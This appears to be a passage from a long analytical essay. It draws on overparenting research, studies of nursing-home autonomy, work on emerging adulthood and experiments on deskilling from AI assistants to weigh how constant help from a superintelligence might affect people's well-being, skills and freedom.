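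Bradshaw and colleagues searched for all the quantitative research on autonomy and control in residential care and found only two randomized trials, which were too different to combine. In one, residents given more experience of autonomy became less anxious, and in the other they became more physically active. The remaining evidence is correlational. Residents who experienced more autonomy had better well-being (*r* = 0.33, 18 studies), and those who felt more controlled had worse well-being (*r* = −0.16, eight studies).

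The correlation of 0.33 is about twice as strong as the pooled correlations of overparenting with anxiety or depression. But some of the autonomy measures also cover feeling capable and feeling close to others, which overlap with well-being, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. When Bradshaw and colleagues looked only at how much residents felt others supported their autonomy, the correlation was 0.26. Cheerful residents may also judge their carers more generously, as cheerful students may do with their parents.

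The link with control was less consistent. Residents who felt controlled had worse psychological well-being (*r* = −0.28) but no worse physical well-being (*r* = 0.02). Men seemed to suffer more from control than women, and the estimate for all-female samples was close to zero. These differences come from only eight studies, six of them French, and may not replicate.

The residents' accounts better explain when care feels like control. Some complained that they had to follow the same rules as everyone else, whatever they could still do for themselves. Others had to go to bed at 6 p.m. But some were glad to give up certain tasks, such as cooking, and one said of being dependent, "that is a feeling of safety". Several thought the difference depended on the nurses, including their faces and manner. So having meals provided could be a relief to a resident who was tired of cooking but feel like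 a defeat to one who wasn't.

Control may also be less important than knowing what will happen. In 1976 Richard Schulz reported an experiment in which students visited older people living in an institution. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, some only knew the schedule in advance, some had visits at random times and some had no visits. According to Herbst-Damm and Kulik (2005), residents who could control or predict the visits were happier and healthier than those who had no visits. Those who could only predict the visits did about as well as those who controlled them, which counts against the idea that the benefit came from choice itself.

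Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended and published the results in 1978. The residents who had benefited from the visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. Perhaps losing a good thing is worse than never having had it. Langer and Rodin's residents may have kept their gains because the administrator had told them that the responsibility was theirs, whereas Schulz's residents lost their visits when the students left. But this explanation is a guess, because Schulz began with only 40 people and some had died by the follow-up.

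### When staff reward dependence

People can also become dependent without anyone overruling them. The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues spent years observing how nursing-home staff respond when residents wash or dress themselves and when residents let others do it. Baltes, Burgess and Stewart observed six staff members and their 48 patients for an hour on each of 11 mornings (*Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*). Barton, Baltes and Orzech observed 17 staff members and 36 residents (*Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, 1980).

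The longest of these studies, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, covered 40 residents for 14 days at a time on three occasions, three months apart. When residents behaved dependently in looking after themselves, the people around them consistently responded with support. When residents looked after themselves, they got no response. A woman would therefore have company if she waited for help with her cardigan, but not if she buttoned it herself. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Living arrangements*, this can create a feedback loop in which residents become more and more dependent and stop doing things for themselves.

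The observations show what staff do, but they don't show that residents become dependent because of it. Staff may be responding to residents who already need help. Barton and colleagues cite earlier findings that residents' dependence can change when their surroundings do, which supports Baltes's explanation. But the pattern of behavior was similar in short-term and long-term residents. If attention steadily trained residents into dependence, the long-term residents should have been more dependent, unless most of the training happens soon after they arrive.

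This kind of dependence differs from both of the daughter's grievances, since the woman with the cardigan has neither lost a choice nor taken offense. She has a good reason to wait for help. Some parents may give their children a similar reason by being warmest when they rescue them.

### What a superintelligence's help would imply

Nobody has tested how people feel about constant help from something that is better than everyone at nearly everything, so we can only reason about it. When a father takes over his daughter's bill, she learns something about his opinion of her only if he would have been less likely to do it for someone he trusted more. Let *T* mean that he takes over, *U* that he thinks she is unable to handle the bill, and *C* that he thinks she is capable. By Bayes' rule,

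$$\frac{P(U \mid T)}{P(C \mid T)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(T \mid U)}{P(T \mid C)}$$

The left side is the odds that he doubts her, given that he took over. Suppose she starts by thinking both opinions are equally likely, and that he would take over 80 percent of the time if he doubted her but only 20 percent of the time if he didn't. The last fraction is then 4, so after the phone call she should think there is an 80 percent chance he doubts her.

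Suppose a superintelligence corrects everyone's bills, including those of accountants. It would correct a person's bills whether or not it thought she was capable, so she learns nothing from the help about its opinion of her. A child can also infer from a parent's help that other people her age manage alone. But if nobody handles their own bills, the person has no such peers to compare herself with. Help of this kind might feel more like an ordinary convenience than a rescue.

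This argument depends on the help being the same for everyone. If a superintelligence let some people handle their own bills because it judged them able to, everyone else would learn that it had judged them less able. That might hurt more than a father's doubts, because the daughter can tell herself that her father is a worrier, but she would find it harder to dismiss the opinion of something that is nearly always right.

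People might also conclude from universal help that their own effort isn't needed, like the child in Mackey's example whose parents do her math. This might make them feel useless even if it doesn't make them anxious. The residents in Langer and Rodin's study may have benefited from their plants partly because the plants depended on them.

Treating everyone alike doesn't give anyone a choice. Nursing-home residents objected to rules because the rules applied to everybody, including people who could have managed without them. Even a caregiver that predicted the daughter's wishes perfectly would be choosing for her. If a landlord overcharged her, she might want to dispute it, move out, or let it go because he had been kind to her. A superintelligence could pick the option she would have picked, but she would not have weighed the options herself.

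Whether she minds may depend on whether she agreed to the arrangement. She might be happy to hand over all her bills, like the residents who were happy to stop cooking, but want to deal with her landlord herself. If the superintelligence settled something with the landlord before she heard about it, she might not feel controlled. Questionnaires about autonomy measure whether people feel free to choose, so her answers would show nothing wrong until she found out what the superintelligence had been deciding for her.

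## Whether later independence in emerging adulthood is a harm

A student whose father disputes her bills when she is nineteen may dispute them herself at thirty. If so, his help delayed her independence without preventing it, and the harm is whatever she suffered from the delay. The overparenting studies can't show whether this happens, because most of their participants were students in their late teens or early twenties. Some of what researchers count as harm at that age, such as doubt about coping alone, may only mean that people now become independent later than their grandparents did.

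### Arnett's proposal

Jeffrey Arnett argued in *Emerging Adulthood* (2000) that the years from 18 to 25 had become a separate period of life in industrialized countries. People of that age have left the dependency of childhood but have not yet taken on the lasting responsibilities of adults. He thought this made them freer than people of any other age to try out partners, jobs and beliefs.

Some of his evidence came from American population statistics of the 1990s. More than 95 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 lived with a parent, and about 75 percent of 30-year-olds had married, but between those ages no way of living was typical. Most people left home by 18 or 19. About a third went to college and still relied partly on their parents, and about 40 percent left to live independently and work full time. About 40 percent moved back in with their parents and out again at least once. Only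 about 10 percent of men and 30 percent of women stayed at home until they married.

Arnett also reported how 519 people answered when asked whether they had reached adulthood. Most of those in their late teens and early twenties said they had in some respects but not in others. Nearly a third of those in their late twenties and early thirties still didn't feel fully adult. In several studies, young people said that accepting responsibility for oneself and making independent decisions mattered most in making someone an adult, followed closely by financial independence. They ranked marriage, parenthood and a settled career lowest.

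In a later book, Arnett described five features of emerging adulthood, by then extended to age 29. The University of New Hampshire's *What is Emerging Adulthood* lists them as exploring one's identity; instability in love, work and housing; a focus on oneself while obligations to others are at their lowest; feeling in between adolescence and adulthood; and optimism about what is possible. The 2000 article cited a national poll as evidence of this optimism, in which 96 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 agreed that they were very sure they would someday get to where they wanted to be in life.

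### Free exploration or a lack of good jobs

Instability does not prove that someone is exploring. A 22-year-old who has had three jobs in two years may be finding out what suits her, or she may have had three temporary contracts. Either way, she would count the same in Arnett's figures.

John Bynner, who debated Arnett in the *Journal of Youth Studies* in 2005 and 2006, thinks Arnett's theory pays too little attention to class and the labor market. In his view, European researchers had already described the longer transition to adulthood and had examined more closely how economic change excludes some young people. A graduate whose parents pay her rent during an internship and a school-leaver who can find only casual work may both settle down late, but the graduate has far more freedom to explore.

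In a 2014 article whose title calls emerging adulthood a "dangerous myth", the sociologist James Côté charged that the theory presents economic exclusion as free exploration. If he is right, the mistake could affect policy, because a government that believes 24-year-olds are trying out jobs by choice has little reason to worry about their pay.

Leo Hendry and Marion Kloep object to the idea of life stages. A stage usually means something that nearly everyone goes through in the same order, like puberty, and Arnett's own evidence shows that emerging adulthood is not like that. He cites a survey of 186 traditional cultures in which only 20 percent had any period between adolescence and adulthood. Girls in those cultures usually married at about 16 to 18 and boys at about 18 to 20. Arnett accepts this and calls the period culturally constructed, so he and these critics disagree more about the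 word "stage" than about the facts. The choice of word still affects predictions. If people needed a period of exploration to mature, it would probably outlast a change in the economy. If the period is a by-product of long schooling and scarce good jobs, it could shrink or continue indefinitely once jobs stopped mattering.

Another objection is that the label itself may do harm. In Scientific American's *Yet Another Stage of Life?*, a research psychologist points to a Pew study in which most people in their twenties had jobs and lived away from their parents. He worries that calling the whole age group unstable could push more of them toward dysfunction, because people would come to expect it.

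Arnett anticipated the point about class in his 2000 article. He granted that a woman who has a child at 16 and then alternates between welfare and low-paid work has little chance to explore, and that the same is true of a man who leaves school and can't find a job. He thought class might matter more than ethnicity. He also suggested that working-class people might explore just as much, but more through work and less through education, and he left this for others to investigate. This concession is fair, but it leaves open how many young people his theory describes.

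In *Oh, Grow Up!* (2010), Arnett argued that older people see the young as "late" or selfish for taking up stable work, marriage and parenthood later than earlier generations did, although there is no evidence that they are worse people or worse off. This doesn't answer Côté, who blames the economy, not the young. The claim that they are no worse off may also be out of date. Cruciani, Fontana and colleagues (2024), in *Mentalized Affectivity, Helicopter Parenting, and Psychopathological Risk in Emerging Adults*, cite increasing rates of depressive disorders at this age and a 2021 American survey in which 18.6 percent of people aged 18 to 25 had had a major depressive episode. That survey took place during the pandemic, though, and a rise in depression during decades of later marriage doesn't show that either caused the other.

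### Why independence comes earlier or later

Calling today's young adults late assumes a timetable for adulthood. According to Branaman and Ostroot's *Precarious Lives*, the standard American one dates only from about the 1940s, and most people could follow it because of postwar affluence. Around 1960, according to Noba's textbook chapter *Emerging Adulthood*, few people studied beyond secondary school, most young men worked full time by the end of their teens, and half of all women who married did so by about 20.

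Around 1900, according to Arnett, Americans finished school and started work earlier than they do now but left home later, and most did not marry until their early or middle twenties. When the psychologist G. Stanley Hall published the first major study of adolescence in 1904, he wrote that it ended at 24. Living with one's parents at 23 would have seemed less strange to Hall than to a reader in 1960.

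The availability of jobs explains some of the change. *Growing Up Too Slowly?*, a blog post on Outside the Beltway, reports the researchers Hill and Redding's argument that people reach adulthood later when jobs that bring financial independence are scarce or require more training. Well-paid factory jobs were plentiful in the 1950s but not in the 1890s. On this argument, the early independence of the postwar years resulted from unusually good conditions, and its disappearance is weak evidence about the character of young people.

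Schooling matters for the same reason, because students can rarely support themselves. Arnett reports that the share of young Americans who went on to higher education rose from 14 percent in 1940 to over 60 percent by the mid-1990s. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges reports a more recent decline, from 70 percent of high school graduates in 2016 to 62 percent in 2022. The median ages at marriage in the United States have kept rising even so.

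| Year | Women | Men | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | about 22 | Noba |
| 1970 | about 21 | about 23 | Arnett |
| 1996 | 25 | 27 | Arnett |
| 2022 | 28.6 | 30.5 | Maricopa Community Colleges |

Marriage is an imperfect sign of independence, since a single woman of 28 may have supported herself for a decade. Part of the change in these ages comes from custom and has little to do with money. EBSCO's *Emerging Adulthood* mentions career goals of both sexes and wider acceptance of sex outside marriage. Arnett gives the example of young Mormons, who live in the same economy as other Americans but marry and have children much earlier because their church forbids premarital sex and values large families.

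Both causes also help explain differences between countries. In the mid-1990s, women's median age at marriage was 26.2 in Germany and 26.9 in Japan, but 20.0 in India and 18.7 in Nigeria. Arnett expected the gap to narrow as poorer countries grew richer, because families would need young people's labor less urgently and better-paid jobs would require more schooling. He thought emerging adulthood might be normal worldwide by the end of this century. Prolonged dependence tends to spread with wealth, which is hard to explain if it comes from weakness of character.

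Parents are helping their children for longer. *The Parent Trap?* (2012), an essay in the University of Texas alumni magazine *The Alcalde*, reports several reasons from researchers who surveyed families. Young people spend extra years in school to get into well-paid careers, those who don't go to college need even more help while they work irregular hours for low pay, and cheap calls and email make it easier to stay in touch. These reasons could explain the longer help even if parents have not become more anxious or children lazier.

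### Heavy support with good or mixed results

Some studies link heavy parental support to better outcomes. Fingerman, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Helicopter Parents and Landing Pad Kids*, studied 592 grown children, with an average age of almost 24, to check media claims that intense support does harm. Schiffrin and Liss (2014), in *Helping or Hoovering*, summarize the study as finding that those with highly involved parents were more satisfied with their lives and better adjusted psychologically. They also cite a 2009 study by Shoup and colleagues, in which college students with highly involved parents were more engaged and satisfied with college and more confident of their personal competence, but had lower grades.

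These results may not actually contradict the link between helicopter parenting and anxiety, because the studies may have measured something else. Schiffrin and Liss point out that neither study separated the amount of parental involvement from its type, so supportive parents could have outweighed controlling ones in the results.

Brigham Young University's *Helicopter parenting control vs support makes all difference* describes a study of emerging adults that compared two groups of parents who hovered to a similar, fairly low degree. Between 50 and 70 percent of the parents were supportive with some hovering, and their children had the best outcomes. Another 15 to 20 percent were controlling with some hovering, and their children struggled with low engagement in school, delinquency or depression. One would expect this difference if what matters is whether help feels like control, but depressed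 or delinquent young people may also attract more control.

According to the survey team's own essay, parents and grown children alike were uneasy about intense support and saw it as a sign of damaging over-involvement, and parents who thought their children were too dependent were less satisfied with their own lives. Young people who received a lot of help did well by the study's measures, yet many of those involved thought something was wrong. The essay suggests that such arrangements violate long-standing American ideals of autonomy. If so, part of the discomfort of being helped comes from believing that one shouldn't need help.

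Parents' spending is easier to measure than hovering. The sociologist Laura Hamilton (2013) used data from the US National Center for Education Statistics in *More is More or More is Less?* and found that students whose parents paid more towards college had lower grades but were more likely to graduate. According to eCampus News' *Parents financial support may not help college grades*, the pattern for grades held for both the amount parents paid and their share of the total cost, and across all kinds of four-year colleges. Hamilton stressed that the effect on grades was modest, and a news report by Robert Preidt quotes her as saying that this was true whatever the family's class.

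Hamilton's explanation is that supported students stay out of serious academic trouble while "dialing down their academic effort" (UC Merced, *Parents' Financial Help Linked to Lower GPAs, Higher Graduation Rates*, 2013). That would explain both the lower grades and the higher graduation rates. A student who pays her own way has more reason to work hard in each course but may have to drop out if she runs short of money.

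Part of the pattern could have other causes. Suppose two groups of 100 students are equally able, and money troubles force the ten weakest students in the unsupported group to leave. The average grade of the remaining 90 goes up although nobody has worked harder, so comparing only students still enrolled would make support look worse for grades than it is. Causation could also run the other way, since a student who loses a scholarship because of poor grades may need more money from his parents.

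Whether the support was good for these students depends on what one values. A degree is usually worth more than a slightly better grade, so most families would probably accept the trade. Still, if Hamilton is right, the help made these students try less hard, even though it left them better off overall.

### Stunting or mismatch

There are two ways to read this evidence. One, the stunting view, is that people mature because they have to. They learn to manage money, keep a job and make decisions when nobody will do these things for them, so prolonged dependence leaves them less capable and less confident, whatever its causes. The other, the mismatch view, is that depending on one's parents at 24 is a sensible response to long schooling and insecure work. On this view, dependence hurts mainly when a person is much more dependent than their peers, because they feel left behind and others may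 think less of them.

Koganzon (2010), in *The New Atlantis*, gives a philosophical reason for the stunting view. She objects that the case for emerging adulthood assumes people are most self-realized when they choose most freely and are least constrained by necessity. If she is right to reject that ideal, removing necessity might take away something people need to become themselves. Her argument would apply more strongly to superintelligent care than to a few extra years of parental support.

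Arnett reports some evidence that fits the same view. Risky behavior such as binge drinking peaks between 18 and 25. In longitudinal data, substance use peaks in the early twenties, falls steeply after marriage and falls further after people become parents. Arnett thinks the responsibilities of marriage and parenthood restrain people. If so, people who never took on such responsibilities might keep behaving as they did at 22. But people who marry may already have been ready to settle down, which would lower their drinking whether or not they married.

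The best evidence for the mismatch view is Arnett's contrast between the United States and Europe. Among Americans in their early twenties, those still living with their parents tended to be the least close to them and to have the poorest psychological adjustment. In European studies, those who lived at home tended to be happier with their living situation than those who had left. If dependence alone caused the harm, Europeans living at home should have been worse off too.

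The contrast could have other explanations. When most Americans leave home by 19, those who stay are more likely to have had problems already. Being happy with one's living situation is also different from being well adjusted, so the American and European findings may not conflict. Arnett notes that the Europeans had a great deal of autonomy in their parents' homes, which could explain their contentment whatever their peers were doing.

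Living at home differs from having helicopter parents. Cruciani and colleagues studied 913 Italians aged 18 to 29, nearly three quarters of whom lived with their parents. Those who reported more helicopter parenting by their mothers still had more symptoms of depression. Because living at home was normal in this group, the finding is some evidence against a pure mismatch view. It isn't decisive, because the participants may have compared their mothers with less intrusive ones. The study also recruited participants by referral, so they don't represent Italy as a whole.

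### A society in which nobody needs to become self-supporting

Let *P* be how much a person depends on others, *P̄* the average for people of the same age in the same society, and *D* the person's distress. A simple equation that allows for both views is

$$D = c + \alpha P + \beta (P - \bar{P})$$

Here α is the harm that dependence does regardless of how dependent one's peers are, β is the harm of being more dependent than one's peers, and *c* is everything else about the society that affects distress. On the stunting view α is large, while on a pure mismatch view it is zero and all the harm comes from β.

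Within one society *P̄* is the same for everyone, so a survey there can estimate only the sum α + β. Suppose the sum is 0.05, meaning that a person one standard deviation more dependent than another has 0.05 standard deviations more distress. That result fits both views equally well, and surveying more people in the same society would not help distinguish them.

If superintelligent care raised everyone's dependence by three standard deviations, the average person would still be no more dependent than their peers, so the β term would drop out of the average. Average distress wouldn't change if the whole 0.05 is β, but would rise by 0.15 standard deviations if the whole 0.05 is α. That rise would put the average person at about the 56th percentile of today's distribution. Both forecasts assume a straight-line relationship, which hasn't been tested at such extremes.

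Comparing societies with different levels of dependence would separate α from β if *c* were the same everywhere, but *c* varies with countries' health care, job markets and how willing people are to admit that they feel anxious. Any of these differences could outweigh a small effect of dependence.

The two views also differ about more than distress. The stunting view predicts that many people would reach forty without the confidence that comes from managing alone, and would still feel in between adolescence and adulthood. Arnett's surveys make this plausible, because financial independence was one of the main things that made young people feel adult, and few people could have it if nobody needed an income. The mismatch view predicts that the idea of adulthood would change along with the economy, as it did between 1900 and 1960, so that a 35-year-old who had never paid a bill would feel no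 more immature than an office worker today who has never grown food.

On the mismatch view, the people who lived through the change might be the worst off. Someone who had been proud of supporting herself for twenty years would compare her new life with her old one, even if her neighbors now lived the same way, and her grandchildren might not understand what she missed.

The parenting data can't settle which view is right, because they all come from societies in which most people eventually support themselves. A 23-year-old whose parents pay her rent usually expects to pay it herself one day, and her parents are usually helping her toward that. The good results in Fingerman's study may depend on help that leads to independence. Even the students in Hamilton's study cut their effort only to a level that still earned them a degree, probably because a degree would matter later, and nobody knows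 how far they would have cut it otherwise.

The bad results have the same limitation. A 28-year-old who still lives with his parents in a country where most people have left may be unhappy because he lacks skills he needs, or because his friends have moved on without him. In a society where nobody needed those skills and nobody moved on, neither reason would apply in the same way. People who inherit enough money never to work are an imperfect test too, because they live among people who have to earn a living, so any unhappiness they felt could come from dependence or from being unusual.

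## What carries over from parents to a superintelligence

Using the parenting studies to predict life under superintelligent care means applying their findings to a population that nobody can study yet. Philosophers of science call this extrapolation, and their tests for whether it is justified require more than a resemblance between the two cases.

### When a finding carries over

The philosopher Daniel Steel's main example in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is aflatoxins, poisons that molds produce. Researchers knew that aflatoxins caused cancer in rats but had found no such effect in mice, and they needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. They couldn't ethically give the poison to randomly chosen people, so, according to Trott in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, they compared how the three species break it down. The early steps are similar in all three. The rat was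 the better guide because mice then detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans don't, and because human cells in a dish developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats.

Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers compare the two cases at the steps where they are most likely to differ, without having to know the whole chain from cause to effect. We could not know the whole chain for a superintelligence, and if we already knew how its care affects people, we would not need the parenting studies. Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle.

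The philosopher Paul Bartha has a similar test for arguments by analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates with geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The test is whether the steps in the proof about rectangles could also work in three dimensions, not how much a box resembles a rectangle. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) concludes that the two approaches are "not different in spirit". Under both, a finding carries over when the mechanism that produced it is present in the new case and nothing there blocks it.

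Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, explains that even then, Steel's argument shows only that a cause has an effect in the same direction in at least part of the new population. It doesn't show how large the effect is. The argument also requires that the mechanisms connecting cause and effect don't work against each other.

Overparenting as a whole does not meet that requirement. The Hong Kong students reported both more positive and more negative mood in the fortnights when their mothers hovered more, so help may do good in one way and harm in another. A superintelligence could change the balance between the two. We therefore have to ask, for each mechanism, whether the differences between a parent and a superintelligence would block it, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

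Studies of adults who use AI assistants can serve roughly the same purpose as studies of human cells in a dish did for aflatoxins. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is very different from lifelong care, but studying it lets researchers check some of the steps in adults, with a helper that isn't their parent.

### Anxious parents and mistaken parents

A mother who phones her son's professor because she can't bear the thought of him failing may teach him that failure is unbearable, and the genes she passed on may make him anxious whatever she does. Any part of the correlation between overparenting and anxiety that comes from parents' fear or inherited genes would not carry over to a superintelligence, which shares no genes with the people in its care and need not be afraid for them.

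A caregiver could keep a person frightened by helping them avoid what they fear. In trials of the SPACE program, children's anxiety fell when their parents learned to stop giving this kind of help. If a superintelligence always makes phone calls for a woman who dreads them, she will go on dreading them, because she never finds out that they are harmless. This effect doesn't depend on the caregiver's feelings, so it would carry over to a superintelligence, but mainly for people who already fear something.

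Constant protection might also suggest that the world is dangerous, even if the protector is calm, but it could just as well suggest that the world is safe, in the way that regular elevator inspections make most people feel safer.

Parents also make mistakes. A father may push his son into the wrong degree, or embarrass his daughter by phoning her manager. Questionnaires ask whether parents make important decisions for their children, but not whether those decisions were good, so some of the distress may come from bad help. A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer mistakes, and it might avoid side effects that parents overlook. In *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students*, exercise and how students felt about their bodies accounted for part of the link with later depression. A caregiver that kept people exercising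 could prevent that part of the harm.

People can lose practice even when the help they get is free of mistakes, though. Liu and colleagues had given their assistant the correct solution to every problem, and people still did worse after they lost access to it. Better help may even leave people with less practice. A daughter whose father often gets her bills wrong, for example, will learn to check them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on how people work with AI, describes an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

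A very capable helper also has more reason to take over completely. The same review reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems made decisions together. When the AI was the stronger partner, the pair did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. Most of those systems were older than today's and results varied widely, but one trial with a newer model fits the pattern. Doctors scored 76 percent on a test of diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4's help and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A father who lets his daughter do half the work on her tax return gives up little accuracy, but a superintelligence that let people do half the work might often have to accept worse results for them.

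### How far the help reaches

Most parents leave their children many problems to solve themselves. A father who handles the tuition bill isn't there when his daughter argues with her roommate, gets lost in a strange city or has to finish an essay overnight. If Bandura is right that confidence comes mainly from one's own successes, she can gain it by dealing with these problems. A superintelligence could deal with all of them for her, which would take away more chances to build confidence than any parenting study has measured.

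People cared for by a superintelligence could still gain some mastery from challenges they chose. People still play chess although computers beat every grandmaster, and they climb mountains that have cable cars. The surveys leave open whether beating a friend at chess gives someone the same confidence as sorting out her own rent, because the students had both kinds of challenge.

### Formed adults, and peers who get no help

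Most people in the parenting studies were between 18 and 25, and many had never rented a flat or held a full-time job. They risk never learning to do such things, while a forty-year-old who already knows how risks forgetting. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through long disuse. The remedy is to resume practice. Liu and colleagues cite an article whose title uses the term "never-skilling", which suits the younger group better because someone who never learned a skill must start from the beginning.

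Evidence about students is therefore a poor guide to what a formed adult would lose, and the direct evidence is thin. In the colonoscopy study, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, experienced doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of procedures done without AI before they got used to it, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. That study is observational and contested. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that clinicians who planned radiation treatment with an AI system became less sharp at planning by hand and checking quality, and less confident in human judgment. The short experiments with AI assistants did not find this loss of confidence, so it may take months to appear. But the evidence for it is a qualitative account of one workplace, and clinicians who work beside a very good system might be right to trust themselves less.

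Only the first generation would have the advantage of having grown up before superintelligent care. Children raised under it would be in the position of the students in the overparenting studies, but to a greater degree.

An overparented student may feel singled out or left behind when her peers manage without help, but not if everybody gets the same care. Those feelings could return if, say, one person in ten refused the care. The others could then see what they no longer did for themselves, although they could also see the refusers making mistakes. The parenting research doesn't cover how people would compare themselves with the caregiver. A student can expect to become as good with bills as her father, but nobody could expect to catch up with a superintelligence.

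### Being able to leave

A student can move out, and even if she doesn't, her parents' power over her shrinks every year. She may eventually look after them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people could not escape a superintelligence's power in this way, however kind it was. He uses Philip Pettit's account of domination, on which someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices and nothing forces them to take account of your interests as you see them, even if they never interfere. A government's power is compatible with freedom because citizens can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow argues that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would be free only as long as it wished, like the pets of a kind owner.

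He also predicts that people who know their luck could run out may live in fear, try to please the AI, and find it hard to make plans. If so, superintelligent care would cause a harm that overparenting rarely causes, since few parents have that much power over a twenty-year-old. Nursing-home residents who felt more controlled did have worse psychological well-being. But this fear would depend on people doubting the AI. After thirty years without a betrayal, they might think about its power no more often than most airline passengers think about the pilot's.

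A right to leave wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because people would also need the skills to live independently. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, compares rule by a benevolent AI to a conservatorship, in which a guardian legally decides for someone who can't. He thinks people would have to choose between submitting and deciding for themselves with worse results. Even if anyone could opt out by saying so, a woman who did this after twenty years would have to relearn how to bank, cook and find work in a society that had stopped expecting anyone to do these things.

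### If the care ends

The AI experiments mostly measure what people can do after the help has stopped, so their relevance depends on whether a superintelligence's help would ever stop. If the system broke down, someone shut it off or a person opted out, the experiments would be direct evidence that people cope worse than if they had been managing alone.

Other research supports this, though some of it is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and then without it. When asking the assistant was cheaper, people asked more often. Those who asked did worse afterwards, but they may have been worse at puzzles to begin with. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a review by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which several studies found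 that people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once it was gone. Having no advantage afterwards doesn't mean that people lost skill.

The experiments are also better evidence that people failed to gain skills than that they lost them. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared participants' test results with their results on three easy problems at the start. People who asked the assistant for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the test problems than on the easy ones, while the control group scored about 1 point higher. But the test problems took three steps and the easy ones took only one. The control group probably kept up because they had practiced on harder problems in between, and the people who copied answers had not. Nobody tested whether those people had got worse at the easy problems, though a decline after fifteen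 minutes would be surprising.

So the experiments are better evidence about people who enter a superintelligence's care while still learning than about people who enter it already competent. For competent people, what matters is how fast a skill decays over years of disuse and how fast it comes back, and none of these experiments ran long enough to measure either. Liu and colleagues do cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse for some time afterwards, so the harm can outlast the session.

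How the care ended would matter too. Parents usually withdraw gradually, and other adults can teach a young person whatever the parents didn't. If a superintelligence stopped caring for everyone at once, few people might be left who could teach. The nursing-home residents declined after the students' visits stopped, which suggests that losing something good may also hurt people whose skills are intact. People who knew the care was temporary could prepare by practicing, as most students do to some extent because they expect to leave home.

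### If the care sometimes fails

Parents fail often. They forget things, fall ill or give bad advice, so their children get some practice at coping on their own. A superintelligence that failed very rarely would give people almost no such practice, so they would be poorly prepared when it did fail.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and cockpits in 1983. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarizes her argument, automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, erodes the skills those tasks need, and makes people responsible for monitoring a system that rarely fails, which they do badly. In a mammography study the review cites, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when researchers gave them incorrect suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

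If a superintelligence's care eroded people's skills, nothing would look wrong at first. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* calls the early loss of skill "asymptomatic" because the system's benefits conceal it. One hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

The administrator had a point, and some arithmetic shows how far it goes. Let *s* be the share of problems a person would solve if she had always managed alone, and *s′* the smaller share she can solve after years of care. If the care solves everything except for a share *p* of problems, on which it fails and leaves her to cope alone, she solves more problems overall than she would have done without it as long as

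$$p < \frac{1-s}{1-s'}$$

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, *s* was 0.77 and *s′* was 0.71. With those values, care would have to fail on more than about 79 percent of problems to leave her worse off. Even if disuse reduced *s′* to 0.20, care could fail on about 29 percent before that happened. So on average, unreliable care from a superintelligence would still leave her better off than managing alone.

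But the formula counts every problem equally, even though a month-long interruption to the food supply is worse than a thousand wrong bills. Failures could also affect everyone at once. A daughter whose father forgets to pay her rent can ask a friend what to do, but if a system that paid everyone's rent broke down, her friends would know as little as she did. The harm from lost skills would therefore be small most of the time and occasionally very large, and we can't estimate how large from the parenting surveys or the AI experiments.

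### If the care never ends

If the care never ended or failed, people would never need the skills they had lost, and most of what the AI experiments measure would stop being a practical harm.

Low self-efficacy might also trouble people in a superintelligence's care less than it troubles students. Most people have almost no confidence that they could land an airplane, but this doesn't make them anxious because nobody expects them to. A student who doubts she can cope with a job, however, will soon need one. If her anxiety comes from the gap between what life will demand and what she thinks she can do, removing the demand would remove the anxiety. In Steel's terms, this would be a disrupting factor, something in the new case that blocks a mechanism known from the old one. But nobody has tested this, and a general belief that one can't cope may hurt even when there is nothing to cope with.

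Feeling controlled harms people while they are still being cared for. The Hong Kong students' autonomy satisfaction dipped while their mothers were still helping, and nursing-home residents complained about rules they lived under every day. Of the harms in the parenting literature, this one is the most likely to persist under permanent care, provided people notice and mind that others make decisions for them. Feeling useless could persist too, since under permanent care nobody would need a person's work.

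People might also lose persistence in things they still did for themselves. In the experiments with young children, after adults took over a block puzzle, the children gave up sooner on a different task, the glued box. If that happened to adults, someone whose every chore was done for her might find it harder to keep practicing the piano. Liu and colleagues think the effect could build up, because each task people hand over makes the next one feel like more effort to do alone.

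*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes research on what generative AI does to people's abilities as "young, small, and largely correlational", and says that meta-analyses of earlier technologies such as calculators point against a loss of ability. But a calculator leaves its owner to decide what to calculate, so this evidence is only moderately reassuring about care that would make the decisions as well as do the work.

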